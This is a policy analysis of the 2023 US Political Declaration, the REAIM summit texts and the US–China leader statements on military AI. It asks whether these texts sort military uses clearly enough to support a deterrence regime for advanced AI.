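# Military AI declarations and the 2024 Biden–Xi nuclear statement as a basis for rules on permitted uses

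## What the documents are and what a deterrence regime would ask of them

Since 2023, governments have issued a series of short, non-binding texts on how armed forces should use artificial intelligence (AI). The United States drafted one of them, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy (the Political Declaration), and invited other states to endorse it. Three more came out of the international summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The shortest is a sentence from a November 2024 meeting in Lima, where Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Donald Trump and Xi added their own exchanges in 2026.

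If rivals such as the United States and China want to deter each other from pursuing the most dangerous AI projects, they need some shared idea of which projects are acceptable. Documents in which governments have already described responsible military AI seem like a place to find one.

### The documents in order

- 16 February 2023: The United States unveils the Political Declaration in The Hague.
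- 16 February 2023: Governments at the first REAIM summit, also in The Hague, agree the Call to Action.
- 1 November 2023: Vice President Kamala Harris announces that 32 states have endorsed the Political Declaration, now in its final form.
- September 2024: The second REAIM summit, in Seoul, produces the Blueprint for Action.
- 16 November 2024: Biden and Xi affirm human control over nuclear use (the Lima statement).
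- February 2026: The third REAIM summit, in A Coruña, Spain, produces the Pathways to Action.
- 14–15 May 2026: Trump and Xi meet in Beijing and agree that their governments will hold talks on AI.
- 25 September 2026: After a summit in Washington, the White House announces a US–China dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents.
- 19 November 2026: Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen and, by the US account, agree that humans should take part in military decisions that involve AI (the Shenzhen understanding).

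The Call to Action came out of the first REAIM summit, which the Netherlands hosted with South Korea in The Hague. Some 2,000 delegates from governments, companies, universities and civil society attended (Government of the Netherlands, 2023). The United States presented its own text, the Political Declaration, at the same summit. *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (Steene and Jenks, 2023) gives the fullest account of it. Shawn Steene is a Pentagon official who helped to develop the text, and Chris Jenks is a law professor who advises the US Army.

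The US and China have held separate talks on AI. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) dates the first government-to-government meeting to 14 May 2024, in Geneva, six months before the Biden–Xi statement in Lima. No second round took place because the talks stalled after the second Trump administration took office. At the Beijing summit in May 2026, the two governments agreed to resume talks, and the Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun later confirmed the agreement, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

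Reporting on the September announcement, Berkowitz (2026) wrote in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the two sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", or SI. Prokerala's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) explains that Trump prefers the term because the word "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake. So in US statements from late 2026, "SI" means AI in general, including systems already in service, and not only a future machine that outthinks people. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that both governments announced the incident channel, though Berkowitz found it unclear which incidents would call for its use.

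In a television interview the day after the Shenzhen meeting, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides had agreed that neither should launch a major military operation without a human being involved, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story. The understanding did not extend to AI policy at large. On the day of the meeting, Euronews published *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

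### Declarations, treaties and readouts

None of these texts is a treaty. In a non-binding political declaration, governments state what they intend to do, or what they think states should do, without taking on a legal duty to do it. Steene and Jenks state that the Political Declaration does not change the endorsing states' legal obligations. International humanitarian law, which includes the rules on whom and what soldiers may attack in war, binds armed forces whether or not their governments endorse any declaration. The REAIM texts address a wider audience in softer terms. In the Pathways to Action, REAIM (2026) invites companies, universities and civil society, as well as states, to take a list of steps "as applicable".

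A government can endorse such a text by announcement and needs no parliamentary vote, so endorsements can accumulate quickly. The Political Declaration went from 32 endorsing states at the start of November 2023 to 54 by the following March, according to Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024). The public record of endorsements for the A Coruña text is a web page, the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), whose list of countries is correct "as of today".

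Ratification is the slower step by which a state accepts a treaty as binding. In the United States, the president needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate; in China, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress decides. The United States and Russia both ratified New START, which capped their long-range nuclear forces, provided for inspections and had an end date. It expired in February 2026 without a successor, according to Perry World House (2026), a policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania. If one party seriously breaches a treaty, the others have legal grounds to suspend their own obligations. A state that ignores a declaration it endorsed risks embarrassment, and perhaps less trust from other states in the future.

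States that endorsed the Political Declaration undertook to carry out its measures, make their commitment public and release appropriate information about how they were carrying them out. Steene and Jenks call the declaration a first step and hope it will lead to firmer international norms.

The Lima statement reached the public through readouts, which are each government's own published summaries of a meeting and which the other side need not have approved. The White House readout from Lima covers drug trafficking, North Korean troops in Russia, Taiwan and trade, and its sentence on nuclear weapons is in the middle of a paragraph on AI. Because each government chooses what to include, two readouts of the same meeting can differ widely. *Washington and Beijing Produce Divergent Readouts on Trump-Xi Summit* (2026), a comparison by the consultancy The Asia Group, gives an example from the Beijing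 meeting of May 2026. Chinese officials presented Taiwan as the most important issue between the two countries, and the White House did not mention it. The White House highlighted Chinese commitments on rare earths that the Chinese readouts did not mention.

A point in both governments' readouts is therefore much better evidence of agreement than a point in only one, and an official's remarks on television are weaker evidence than either. Perry World House makes the related point that governments have found it easy to disavow an algorithm that launches nuclear weapons on its own, but have made no formal commitment to renounce one.

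### AI, autonomy, decision support, and nuclear command and control

Steene and Jenks explain that "AI" in the Political Declaration means a machine's capacity to do work that would otherwise take human intelligence, for example recognising patterns or making predictions. A program that picks out tanks in satellite photographs is an example. A system is autonomous to the extent that it operates without further human intervention after activation. Steene and Jenks mention the monitoring systems on space rockets, which trigger self-destruction faster than a person at a screen could when a flight goes wrong.

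AI and autonomy overlap but are not the same. The photo program uses AI but may have hardly any autonomy, if it only processes the pictures an analyst gives it and returns the results. An old contact mine contains no AI, but once a crew has laid it, it explodes without further human action when a ship touches it.

Decision support is software that sorts information or proposes options while a person formally decides. For example, a program might rank twenty possible targets for an artillery officer, who then chooses one. An officer who approves the top suggestion every time without looking at it still formally makes the decision. Steene and Jenks count decision support among the "military AI capabilities" that the Political Declaration covers. They also count weapons, payroll, recruitment and the merging of intelligence data, so the declaration covers a good deal of office work.

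Nuclear command and control is the set of people, procedures and systems that detect an attack, advise leaders, and authorise and transmit a launch order. Suppose a satellite detects heat that could be a missile's exhaust. Radar crews look for the missile, officers brief the president on the findings and the possible responses, and the president decides what to do. If the president decides to launch, a coded order goes to crews in submarines or missile silos. Software could do some of the work at any of these steps, including the president's decision.

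### What deterrence needs

To deter someone is to persuade them not to act by threatening to harm them if they do. It requires a threat, a line that triggers the threat, a way to see whether the other side has crossed the line, and a promise of restraint if it has not. People tend to forget the promise. Suppose a country warns its neighbour that it will destroy one of the neighbour's bridges if the neighbour's troops cross a river. The warning gives the neighbour a reason to keep its troops back only if it believes that the bridge will then be spared. Thomas Schelling, the American economist and nuclear strategist, argued in *Arms and Influence* (1966) that a threat to shoot if someone takes another step works only together with an assurance not to shoot if they stop.

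In a deterrence regime for AI, states would hold back from certain AI projects because rivals threaten a damaging response. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a 2025 proposal, the threat is sabotage.

Some simple arithmetic brings out how much depends on the promise. Let G be what a state would gain from a project that its rival wants to stop, and L what it would lose if the rival responded. Let p be the chance of a response if the state goes ahead. Let q be the chance of a response if it holds back, either because the rival mistakes a harmless project for a dangerous one or because the rival never agreed that the project was harmless. Holding back is the better choice when

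G < (p − q) × L

In a hypothetical case, G is 30 and L is 100. If p is 0.5 and q is 0.05, the right-hand side is 45 and the state holds back. If q rises to 0.3, the right-hand side falls to 20 and the state does better to go ahead, even though the threat and the chance of getting caught haven't changed. A bigger threat can make up for a narrow gap between p and q, but no threat is big enough to deter the state once the gap closes.

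Tolerated projects are AI projects that rivals know about and do not treat as grounds for a deterrent response. Both sides have to know which projects these are. A rival that does not know will respond to the wrong ones. If the state building air-defence software cannot tell whether it counts as harmless, that state has to prepare for an attack on it, perhaps by hiding the work or hurrying to finish. Secrecy makes it harder for the rival to tell one project from another, and q rises further.

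### Four ways a text can treat a use

A document can serve as a guide to what rivals tolerate only if it addresses particular uses of AI. Its drafters can treat a use in four ways. Four hypothetical one-sentence texts about a drone that finds and attacks tanks without an operator's approval illustrate the differences.

- Permission: "States may use drones that find and attack tanks without an operator's approval."
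- Prohibition: "States must not use drones that find and attack tanks without an operator's approval."
- Condition: "States may use drones that find and attack tanks without an operator's approval, provided they have tested them and a commander can recall them."
- Silence: "States should train the operators of drones that people fly by remote control." The tank-hunting drone does not come up.

A rival who reads the permission or the prohibition can tell whether the drone is allowed. To apply the condition, the rival also needs facts about test ranges and recall links, because the same drone may be acceptable in one army and unacceptable in another. If no rule covers the drone, the rival has to guess whether it is allowed.

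The same rule can also be a condition or a prohibition, depending on how broadly one describes the use. Allowing attack drones "only if an operator approves each attack" places a condition on them as a class, but it effectively bans the drone in the example, which is designed to attack without approval.

A text sorts uses if a reader, given a description of a military use of AI, could work out from the text whether that use is accepted.

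### The argument in four premises

The case for resting a deterrence regime on these documents runs as follows.

1. The texts sort military uses of AI into accepted and unaccepted ones.
2. The United States and China accept the same sorting.
3. Each side can see when the other breaches it.
4. Rules on use pick out the AI projects worth deterring.

Therefore, a deterrence regime for advanced AI can build on these texts.

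Premise 1 is a claim about wording that anyone can check against the documents. Premise 2 requires the two governments to agree on which uses are acceptable; it is not enough for each to have its own list. If Washington considered the tank-hunting drone acceptable and Beijing considered it forbidden, each could follow its own rules and still look like a violator to the other. Evidence for Premise 2 has to come from endorsements, readouts and officials' remarks, which differ in strength.

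The third premise concerns what an outsider can learn about another country's armed forces from satellites, spies, inspections or the way a weapon behaves. Better observation raises p in the inequality, because the rival catches more of the real breaches. It also lowers q, because the rival mistakes fewer permitted uses for breaches. Agreement on which uses are permitted lowers q too, since each side then knows which uses not to respond to.

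Premise 4 connects uses of AI to AI projects. A use is something an armed force does with AI, such as letting a drone choose its own targets. A project is something a state or company builds, such as a new, more capable model. The argument works only if rules about uses can identify which projects are dangerous.

The conclusion depends on all four claims. If any of them is false, rivals may still be able to deter each other over AI, but they will need something other than these texts to define which uses are permitted.

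## The US Political Declaration: conditions on how military AI is built and used

The Political Declaration is a good place to start testing the first premise, that the texts sort military uses of AI, because its measures are short and addressed only to states. The final text, reproduced in full in AGORA's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy* (2023), has an opening paragraph, ten measures lettered A to J, and a list of commitments for endorsing states. None of the ten measures requires states to give up a particular use of AI. Nine set conditions on how armed forces build, oversee, test or use it, and measure A is a general instruction to put the principles into practice.

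### The ten measures

| Measure | What states should do | Treatment of uses |
|---|---|---|
| A | Have their armed forces adopt and carry out the principles | Silence |
| B | Take steps, such as legal reviews, to keep use within international law; consider using AI to protect civilians | Condition, plus an encouragement |
| C | Have senior officials oversee the development and deployment of high-consequence applications | Condition |
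| D | Minimise unintended bias | Condition |
| E | Have the relevant staff take appropriate care | Condition |
| F | Let their own defence staff audit methods, data sources and design | Condition |
| G | Train the people who use AI or approve its use | Condition |
| H | Give each capability explicit, well-defined uses and design it for them | Condition |
| I | Test safety, security and effectiveness within those uses, throughout the system's life | Condition |
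| J | Put safeguards in place against failure, such as a way to switch a system off | Condition |

Measure B indirectly prohibits some uses of AI, because international humanitarian law already forbids attacks on civilians. But the same law applies to rifles and artillery, so it doesn't identify which uses of AI in particular are prohibited. Under the second half of B, states should consider how AI could help them follow the laws of war and protect civilians. This is the closest the list comes to a permission, but it approves a purpose without settling which systems serve it. The makers of a surveillance drone and of an autonomous missile could both claim that their product spares civilians.

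Measures C, E and G are about people. Steene and Jenks point out that C applies to development and deployment but not to use. A senior official might approve a weapon for service and then have no part in any strike. Training under G is meant to protect users from automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine so much that they accept whatever it recommends.

The other measures are about the systems themselves. In measure D, the word "unintended" matters because armed forces sometimes want a bias. Steene and Jenks give the example of promotion software that deliberately favours air defence officers. They also explain that measure F gives nobody outside a country's defence establishment a right to inspect anything. The off switch in measure J is only an example of a safeguard, so a missile that nobody can recall might still satisfy the measure if it destroyed itself after losing its target.

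Under the Political Declaration, a tank-hunting drone is acceptable if lawyers have reviewed it, senior officials have overseen its development, its crews understand its limits, engineers have tested it, and it has some safeguard against failure. The Declaration does not require a human to approve each attack.

### From payroll to weapons

The declaration deliberately covers systems ranging from payroll software to weapons. A US fact sheet that Steene and Jenks quote describes norms that apply "regardless of a system's functionality or scope of potential effects". This counts against the first premise, since a text that sorted uses would have to treat systems differently depending on what they do.

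Measure C comes closest to doing so. It separates "high-consequence applications" from the rest, but leaves the term undefined apart from including weapon systems. In their comments on measures I and J, Steene and Jenks add that the worse a failure could be, the more rigorous the testing and the stronger the safeguards should be. A payroll program therefore needs less testing than a missile's guidance system. This is sensible engineering, but it affects how much work a developer has to do and leaves open whether anyone should build the system.

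The declaration's opening paragraph includes the claim that military use of AI "can and should be ethical, responsible, and enhance international security". "Can" means that such use is possible and "should" sets a standard for it, so the sentence doesn't grant a general permission. It does presuppose that armed forces will use AI, just as "surgery can and should be safe" presupposes that surgeons will operate. According to the fact sheet, the declaration preserves states' "ability to responsibly develop and use AI in the military domain", which a government that wanted to ban all military AI could hardly endorse.

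The Declaration therefore accepts military AI as a whole. This acceptance is too broad to be much use to a rival, because it covers payroll programs and tank-hunting drones alike. It is also qualified by the word "responsibly", which refers back to the conditions in the ten measures.

### Three systems and four measures

Three hypothetical systems show how the conditions work. The first is a logistics forecaster that predicts how much fuel and how many spare parts each base will need next month. The second is a targeting aid that scans drone footage for vehicles that look like missile launchers and ranks them for an officer. The third is a general-purpose language model acting as an agent, which takes instructions in ordinary language and carries them out by using other software, for example to search files, write code or send messages.

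The forecaster easily meets these conditions. Its use can be described in one sentence (H). Testers can give it last year's records and compare its predictions with what the bases consumed (I). If it starts to fail, planners can switch it off and return to their old method (J). It is less clear whether senior officials need to oversee it (C), because a bad forecast in wartime could leave a brigade without shells.

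The targeting aid also has a well-defined use, and most readers would call it high-consequence. But Measure I sets no acceptable error rate for testing it. Suppose the footage shows 1,000 vehicles, of which 20 are launchers, and the software classifies 95 per cent of each kind correctly. It will flag 19 launchers and 49 other vehicles, so fewer than a third of its suggestions will be right. An army could still call the 95 per cent score the result of rigorous testing. The safeguards under J have a similar weakness, since an officer can turn the software off only after someone notices the mistakes.

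Governments also disagree over whether to class software like this with weapons or with office tools. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues for treating the whole chain of software that leads to a strike as a weapon system in its own right. It acknowledges that this would mean updating the definition of a lethal autonomous weapon.

A general-purpose agent fits much worse. One staff officer might ask it to summarise maintenance reports, and the next day another might ask the same model to search intelligence files and draft a plan for a strike.

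Under measure H, a system should have explicit, well-defined uses, and its developers should have designed it to fulfil them. The second requirement is hard for a commercial language model to meet, because its developer intended it to handle almost any task people can put into words. Under the first, a broad description such as "helping staff with their work" would be explicit but hardly well defined. An army could instead treat each assignment as a separate capability, approving maintenance summaries but requiring a new review for strike planning. That would be a fair reading of H, but the army would lose much of the benefit of buying a general-purpose model, and someone would have to stop users from typing in other requests.

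The problem with H also affects the other measures. Testers cannot test an agent within its well-defined uses if nobody has defined them (I). They can try it on 500 sample tasks, but a good score is weak evidence about a task that nobody thought to include, and the supplier may replace the model a few months later. An operator can stop an agent (J), but the messages it has sent and the changes it has made to records remain. "Unintended behavior" is also hard to recognise when nobody has specified the intended behaviour. Senior officials approve the deployment (C) before they know what users will ask for. Because C does not cover use, nobody has to seek their approval again when users start planning strikes with an agent deployed as an office assistant.

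The Pentagon already uses such models on a large scale. GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils 'Wartime Footing' for Military AI in Strategy Document* describes GenAI.mil, a platform built to give the department's three million personnel access to generative models. In May 2026 the department announced agreements with eight AI companies to put their systems on its classified networks, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). A strict reading of measure H would rule out fielding any system without defined uses, which makes it the closest of the ten measures to a prohibition. American practice is hard to reconcile with that reading, so either H allows very loose definitions of a use or the US government, which wrote it, no longer follows it.

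### Where the wording came from

Much of the declaration is Pentagon policy adapted for international use. In 2020 the US Department of Defense adopted five ethical principles for AI: responsibility, equity, traceability, reliability and governability. An article for the American Society of International Law, *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), describes the declaration as an international version of the department's texts and of similar NATO principles. Steene and Jenks trace measure D to the principle of equity. Measure F closely follows the principle of traceability.

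The awkward phrase in H, "explicit, well-defined uses", also comes from the 2020 principles, in this case the one on reliability. At the time, the Pentagon's best-known AI project was software that labelled objects in drone video, a use that was easy to specify. The 2023 Declaration repeats the phrase, although general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT were already on the market.

The other main source is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and updated on 25 January 2023, three weeks before the United States unveiled the declaration. The updated version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), covers autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapons and is meant to make failures rarer and less harmful. According to AGORA's plain-text copy, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, the people who authorise or operate these weapons must do so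 "with appropriate care", a phrase that also appears in measure E.

Measure C also has a counterpart in the directive. Two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins, and senior officials must review it again before it enters service. The directive exempts some weapons, such as supervised systems that shoot down incoming missiles. It therefore sorts weapons to a limited extent, by how much approval they need, but bans none. In a June 2026 letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth (Gallego (2026)), Senator Ruben Gallego writes that the directive's procedures also ensure that weapons operate within geographical limits and allow for termination. The declaration includes a version of the termination safeguard in measure J, but has no measure on geographical limits.

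The categories are difficult to apply even inside the Pentagon. Under the directive, a semi-autonomous weapon is one intended to engage only targets that an operator has selected. A drone whose software could choose its own targets may still count as semi-autonomous if the armed forces intend to use it only against targets an operator has selected, so the category may depend on orders rather than on the machine. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, writes that nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

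The first draft of the declaration, from February 2023, had twelve points, while the final version has ten. The drafters dropped a point on human control over nuclear weapons and moved another, on continuing discussions, into the list of commitments. They also made a smaller change that matters for weapons, removing the reference to human judgment from a measure under which staff were to exercise "appropriate care, including appropriate levels of human judgment". The phrase about human judgment comes from Directive 3000.09, where it is a central requirement. Measure G keeps a weaker form of it, under which trained users should be able to make "context-informed judgments".

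The opening of the February text, the U.S. State Department's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023), dealt with international humanitarian law in armed conflict. The final November text is broader because it adds a sentence requiring all military use of AI to comply with applicable international law. That could matter for surveillance or cyber operations in peacetime, when most international humanitarian law does not apply.

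*The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* (2024), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), says that no other country publicly signed the February draft. The United States then revised the draft, and Steene and Jenks credit allies and partners with part of the revision. Some of the softer wording probably came from talks with them.

### Endorsers and the first plenary

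Most of the rise from 32 endorsers to 54 came in the first half of November 2023, when the total reached 47, according to Vergun's Pentagon news story *U.S. Endorses Responsible AI Measures for Global Militaries*. Growth then slowed, and the State Department's list had reached 58 by late November 2024. CNAS found that more than half of the endorsers in March 2024 were European. Japan, Singapore, Libya and the Dominican Republic had also endorsed the declaration by then, but China and Russia had not.

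Endorsing states held their first plenary meeting on 19 and 20 March 2024. The State Department hosted 161 participants from 60 countries, including some that had not endorsed the text. Akin Gump reports that the endorsers planned three working groups on assurance, accountability and oversight, chaired by Austria, Bahrain, Canada, Portugal and the United States.

This part of the project could have made the conditions more exact. A group on assurance, for example, might have agreed what tests a targeting aid should pass or which error rates are too high. Such a standard would still have been a condition, but an outsider could have applied it to a real system.

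### The declaration and Pentagon policy in 2026

The Trump administration has not announced a withdrawal from the declaration, but it has shown little sign of working on it. Perry World House's *UNIDIR AI Policies for Defense and Security* (2026) describes a rapid shift from Biden's multilateral leadership on military AI to a more isolationist approach. In February 2026 the United States did not join the REAIM declaration in A Coruña, as Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026) reports.

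There is no recent public record of meetings of the declaration's working groups. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* suggests that the REAIM summits take over some of the training and assistance "previously done" under the declaration. That wording is thin evidence that the groups have stopped working, but it is the best available. The declaration is most likely dormant, with the United States still nominally supporting it but no longer putting much effort into it.

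Domestic policy has moved faster. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) summarises three memoranda that the Pentagon, which now also calls itself the Department of War, issued on 9 January 2026 to set out an "AI-first" programme to be carried out at wartime speed. That month Hegseth also ordered a policy requiring suppliers to let the military put their models to "any lawful use". According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the order implied that the department would reassess its earlier restraints.

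"Any lawful use" is close to a general permission. Its only condition is lawfulness, which measure B also requires, and US law does not ban autonomous weapons. But the phrase determines what a supplier may forbid, and the Pentagon can still test a model, train its users or refuse to deploy it. An army could therefore buy software for any lawful use and still meet all ten measures.

The policy was meant to remove restrictions like those set by Anthropic, a US AI company, whose safeguards ruled out the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance of Americans. These restrictions did name forbidden uses, but in a company's contract rather than a government's declaration. When Anthropic refused to drop them in early 2026, the Pentagon took what the Arms Control Association calls "unprecedented coercive actions" against it.

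Trump made the general approach presidential policy on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directs agencies to give national security staff broad access to the most advanced models "without delay" and to experiment rapidly across applications. Staff therefore get the model first and look for uses afterwards, roughly the reverse of measure H. Agencies must also ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can switch off or restrict an AI system the armed forces depend on.

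Several of the memorandum's requirements nevertheless closely resemble the declaration's conditions. AI must be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. "Controllability" means being able to monitor a system and take corrective action, which covers much of measure J. The memorandum still requires testing and still holds commanders accountable. It does not mention the Political Declaration, and its instructions on working with allies concern threats from foreign AI, not shared standards.

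Opinions of the memorandum differ. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the US privacy group EPIC accuses the administration of paying "lip service" to civil liberties. Nguyen and Horowitz, in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, assess a policy that makes the military chain of command, rather than outside regulators, accountable for AI. The opening paragraph of the Biden-era declaration also puts military AI under "a responsible human chain of command and control".

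In the same memorandum, Trump rescinded a 2024 national security memorandum by Biden and its associated guidance, which included a framework listing prohibited uses of AI for US national security agencies. For a while, the United States had a domestic text that distinguished permitted from prohibited uses far more clearly than the declaration it was promoting abroad.

Trump also gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09, with a review every year after that. As the deadline approached in early September, Washington Examiner's *Trump's AI mandate* argued that building human control into the systems would do more good than a better definition. The Pentagon had not published a revision by early December 2026, so the 2023 directive remains the latest public version. But a rival has little reason to count on it. GovCIO Media reports that a new Barrier Removal Board can waive any requirement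 that slows AI delivery unless the requirement comes from statute. Directive 3000.09 is department policy, so the board appears able to waive it. Congress has asked to be notified of waivers under the directive, in a provision covered by AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*.

Some senators want to put the conditions into law. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill requiring that operators be able to supervise autonomous weapons, intervene and take manual control. The systems would have to record the data and logic behind their choice of targets, and the Pentagon would have to track failures and near misses. The Arms Control Association notes that the draft also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. The draft's only categorical ban is on AI in decisions to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.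 Otherwise, like the declaration, it accepts the weapons and attaches conditions to them.

### Is the declaration too vague?

An official of Stop Killer Robots, which campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, called the declaration's February draft "the most backwards position seen from any state, in years". The campaign worried that a voluntary text would draw governments away from negotiating a binding one. CNAS supports the declaration but concedes that it is not a detailed framework for regulating military AI.

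The critics can find support in the wording. "Appropriate" or "appropriately" appears in six of the ten measures. They call for appropriate steps, oversight, care, judgments, testing and safeguards, and each government decides for itself what is appropriate. An army that tested a targeting aid for two days and one that tested it for two years could both claim to comply.

Defenders reply that shared practice has to come before rules. In August 2023 a State Department official called the declaration "a launch pad for sustained dialogue". On this view, armed forces that compare their tests and legal reviews will gradually learn what "rigorous" should mean and can then write it down. The slow progress of treaty talks gives this argument some support. The UN weapons convention's 2016 review conference set up a group of government experts on lethal autonomous weapons, and by late 2023 its members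 had still not agreed on a definition of the term. Because the group works by consensus, a few governments can block a treaty that most of the others want. However, the United States is one of the governments that oppose a binding agreement, so it had helped to create the deadlock that the declaration was supposed to get around.

The defence would be persuasive if the working groups had produced common tests or definitions, or still met regularly to work on them. But the groups appear to be idle, so it is unclear where the promised practice would develop. Even active groups would have built common habits mainly among the endorsers, which do not include China.

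## The REAIM summits: what three texts say and who endorsed them

China never endorsed the Political Declaration, but it has taken part in the REAIM summits, so their outcome documents are more likely to contain rules that both the United States and China accept. However, only the Blueprint for Action, from the Seoul summit, comes close to forbidding a use of AI, and China did not endorse it.

### The Call to Action (The Hague, 2023)

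The Call to Action (REAIM, 2023) sets out 25 points, and in most of them the endorsing governments recognise, stress or welcome something. In point 2 they recognise that military AI has potential "at the service of humanity", for example to reduce harm to civilians in war. This is the closest they come to naming an accepted use. As with measure B of the Political Declaration, they approve a purpose, and recognising potential is weaker than giving permission. The text does not mention logistics or intelligence. The Government of the Netherlands reported that Kajsa Ollongren, then the Dutch defence minister, named simpler logistics among the benefits of AI, but that was her own remark.

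The conditions are general. Humans should remain "responsible and accountable" for decisions (point 6), and military staff should understand the AI they use (point 13). Governments should bear in mind that the people overseeing AI have limited time and capacity (point 12). This is sensible, since an officer may have only thirty seconds to check a target, but the point sets no minimum for either. In point 8, the governments warn that an army may fall behind if it adopts AI too slowly and may do inadvertent harm if it adopts AI without enough testing. Both warnings concern the timing of adoption and don't identify any use that armies should rule out.

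The Call to Action contains no prohibition. Reuters' *US, China, other nations urge ‘responsible’ use of military artificial intelligence* quoted human rights experts and academics who complained that it did not deal with AI-guided drones. A reader could not tell from the Call whether the tank-hunting drone is acceptable. The governments partly explain this in point 3, where they admit that they "do not and cannot fully comprehend" what military AI will bring. Just Security's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit*, published the following month, identifies two goals in the text: to keep governments and others talking, and to spread knowledge and good practice.

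### The Blueprint for Action (Seoul, 2024)

The Blueprint is more specific. Its first sentence, as reproduced in The Readable's *Full statement* (2024), lists areas that AI could transform: military operations, command and control, intelligence, training, information management and "logistical support". But this is a prediction about where AI will matter. It doesn't specify which uses are acceptable, and "military operations" is broad enough to cover every air strike.

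Point 2 lists benefits, including two new ones. AI may help peacekeepers, and it may "enhance verification and monitoring capabilities for arms control". Monitoring is unusual because a rival might welcome the other side's use of AI for it. Software that counts missile silos in satellite pictures can reassure both governments that neither is building more. But the same software can also find silos to attack, so a rival that approves of the purpose still has to decide whether to tolerate the system.

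Point 4 comes closest to a sorting by function. The governments recognise five kinds of "high impact applications" that could deserve particular attention from policymakers:

- weapons that use AI
- decision support for combat operations
- cyber operations
- electronic warfare, such as jamming radios and radar
- information operations, such as propaganda

The Political Declaration did not define "high-consequence applications" beyond mentioning weapons, so this list is an advance. Its items could serve as the headings of a future agreement. So far, though, the governments have agreed only on what to discuss, and a state could field all five kinds of system without contradicting point 4.

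Point 5 of the Blueprint comes closest to a prohibition. In it, the governments stress "the need to prevent" AI from contributing to the spread of weapons of mass destruction by states or by non-state actors such as terrorist groups. (The same point has a clause on human control over the use of nuclear weapons.) Treaties and a UN Security Council resolution already forbid much of this conduct, so the Blueprint mainly adds AI to the forbidden means. The provision is also aimed at an outcome, which is easier to agree on than a list of banned systems because the same system can have both harmless and harmful uses. For example, a model that predicts how toxic a molecule will be can help a drug company avoid poisons or help someone else make one.

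Point 6 calls for controls to prevent "irresponsible actors" from acquiring and misusing harmful military AI, but it does not define them. Washington and Beijing would be unlikely to agree on who they are, and each might count the other among them.

The remaining passages are mostly conditions. Under point 9, armed forces should keep "appropriate human involvement", including measures on human judgement and control over the use of force. The United States endorsed this wording ten months after the final Political Declaration was published without the reference to human judgment in its earlier version. Point 12 protects developers by stating that work on responsible AI should "not hamper" research, development and experimentation. A government could cite that sentence to defend an ambitious AI project against a rival's objections. Nothing else in the Blueprint limits how capable a model may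 be.

### Pathways to Action (A Coruña, 2026)

Pathways to Action (2026) shifts the focus from uses to procedures. It again begins with benefits and adds one that the earlier texts lacked, keeping soldiers out of danger. These benefits depend on armed forces applying AI "appropriately", so the passage sets a condition on the purposes it lists.

Paragraph 12, on decision support, is the most useful passage for sorting uses, and it sets a flexible condition. Such systems should "support, not replace, the exercise of human judgement", but the degree of human involvement may vary with the operational context, the function, the technology, and people's training and fatigue. A strict reader could treat the quoted words as a ban on software that makes the decision itself. But if an artillery officer approved every suggestion without looking, an army could still argue that the pace of the battle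 made that degree of involvement appropriate.

Paragraph 15 links systems to "defined use cases" for which engineers have tested them. It closely resembles measure H of the Political Declaration and is hard to apply to general-purpose models for the same reason.

Pathways, in paragraph 11, is the first text in the series to mention artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work, and artificial superintelligence (ASI), which would surpass them. A deterrence regime for advanced AI would be most concerned with projects to build such systems. But Pathways cites them only as examples of progress that may outpace methods of testing and assurance. It does not address whether a state may build such a system or what its armed forces may do with one.

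Several passages of the Blueprint have no counterpart in Pathways:

- the opening list of military functions
- the five high-impact applications
- the spread of weapons of mass destruction
- human control over nuclear weapons
- irresponsible actors

Paragraph 17 mentions terrorist groups again, this time as a threat to an army's own data, which they might steal or corrupt. It sets a security standard for the army and does not address what anyone may use AI for.

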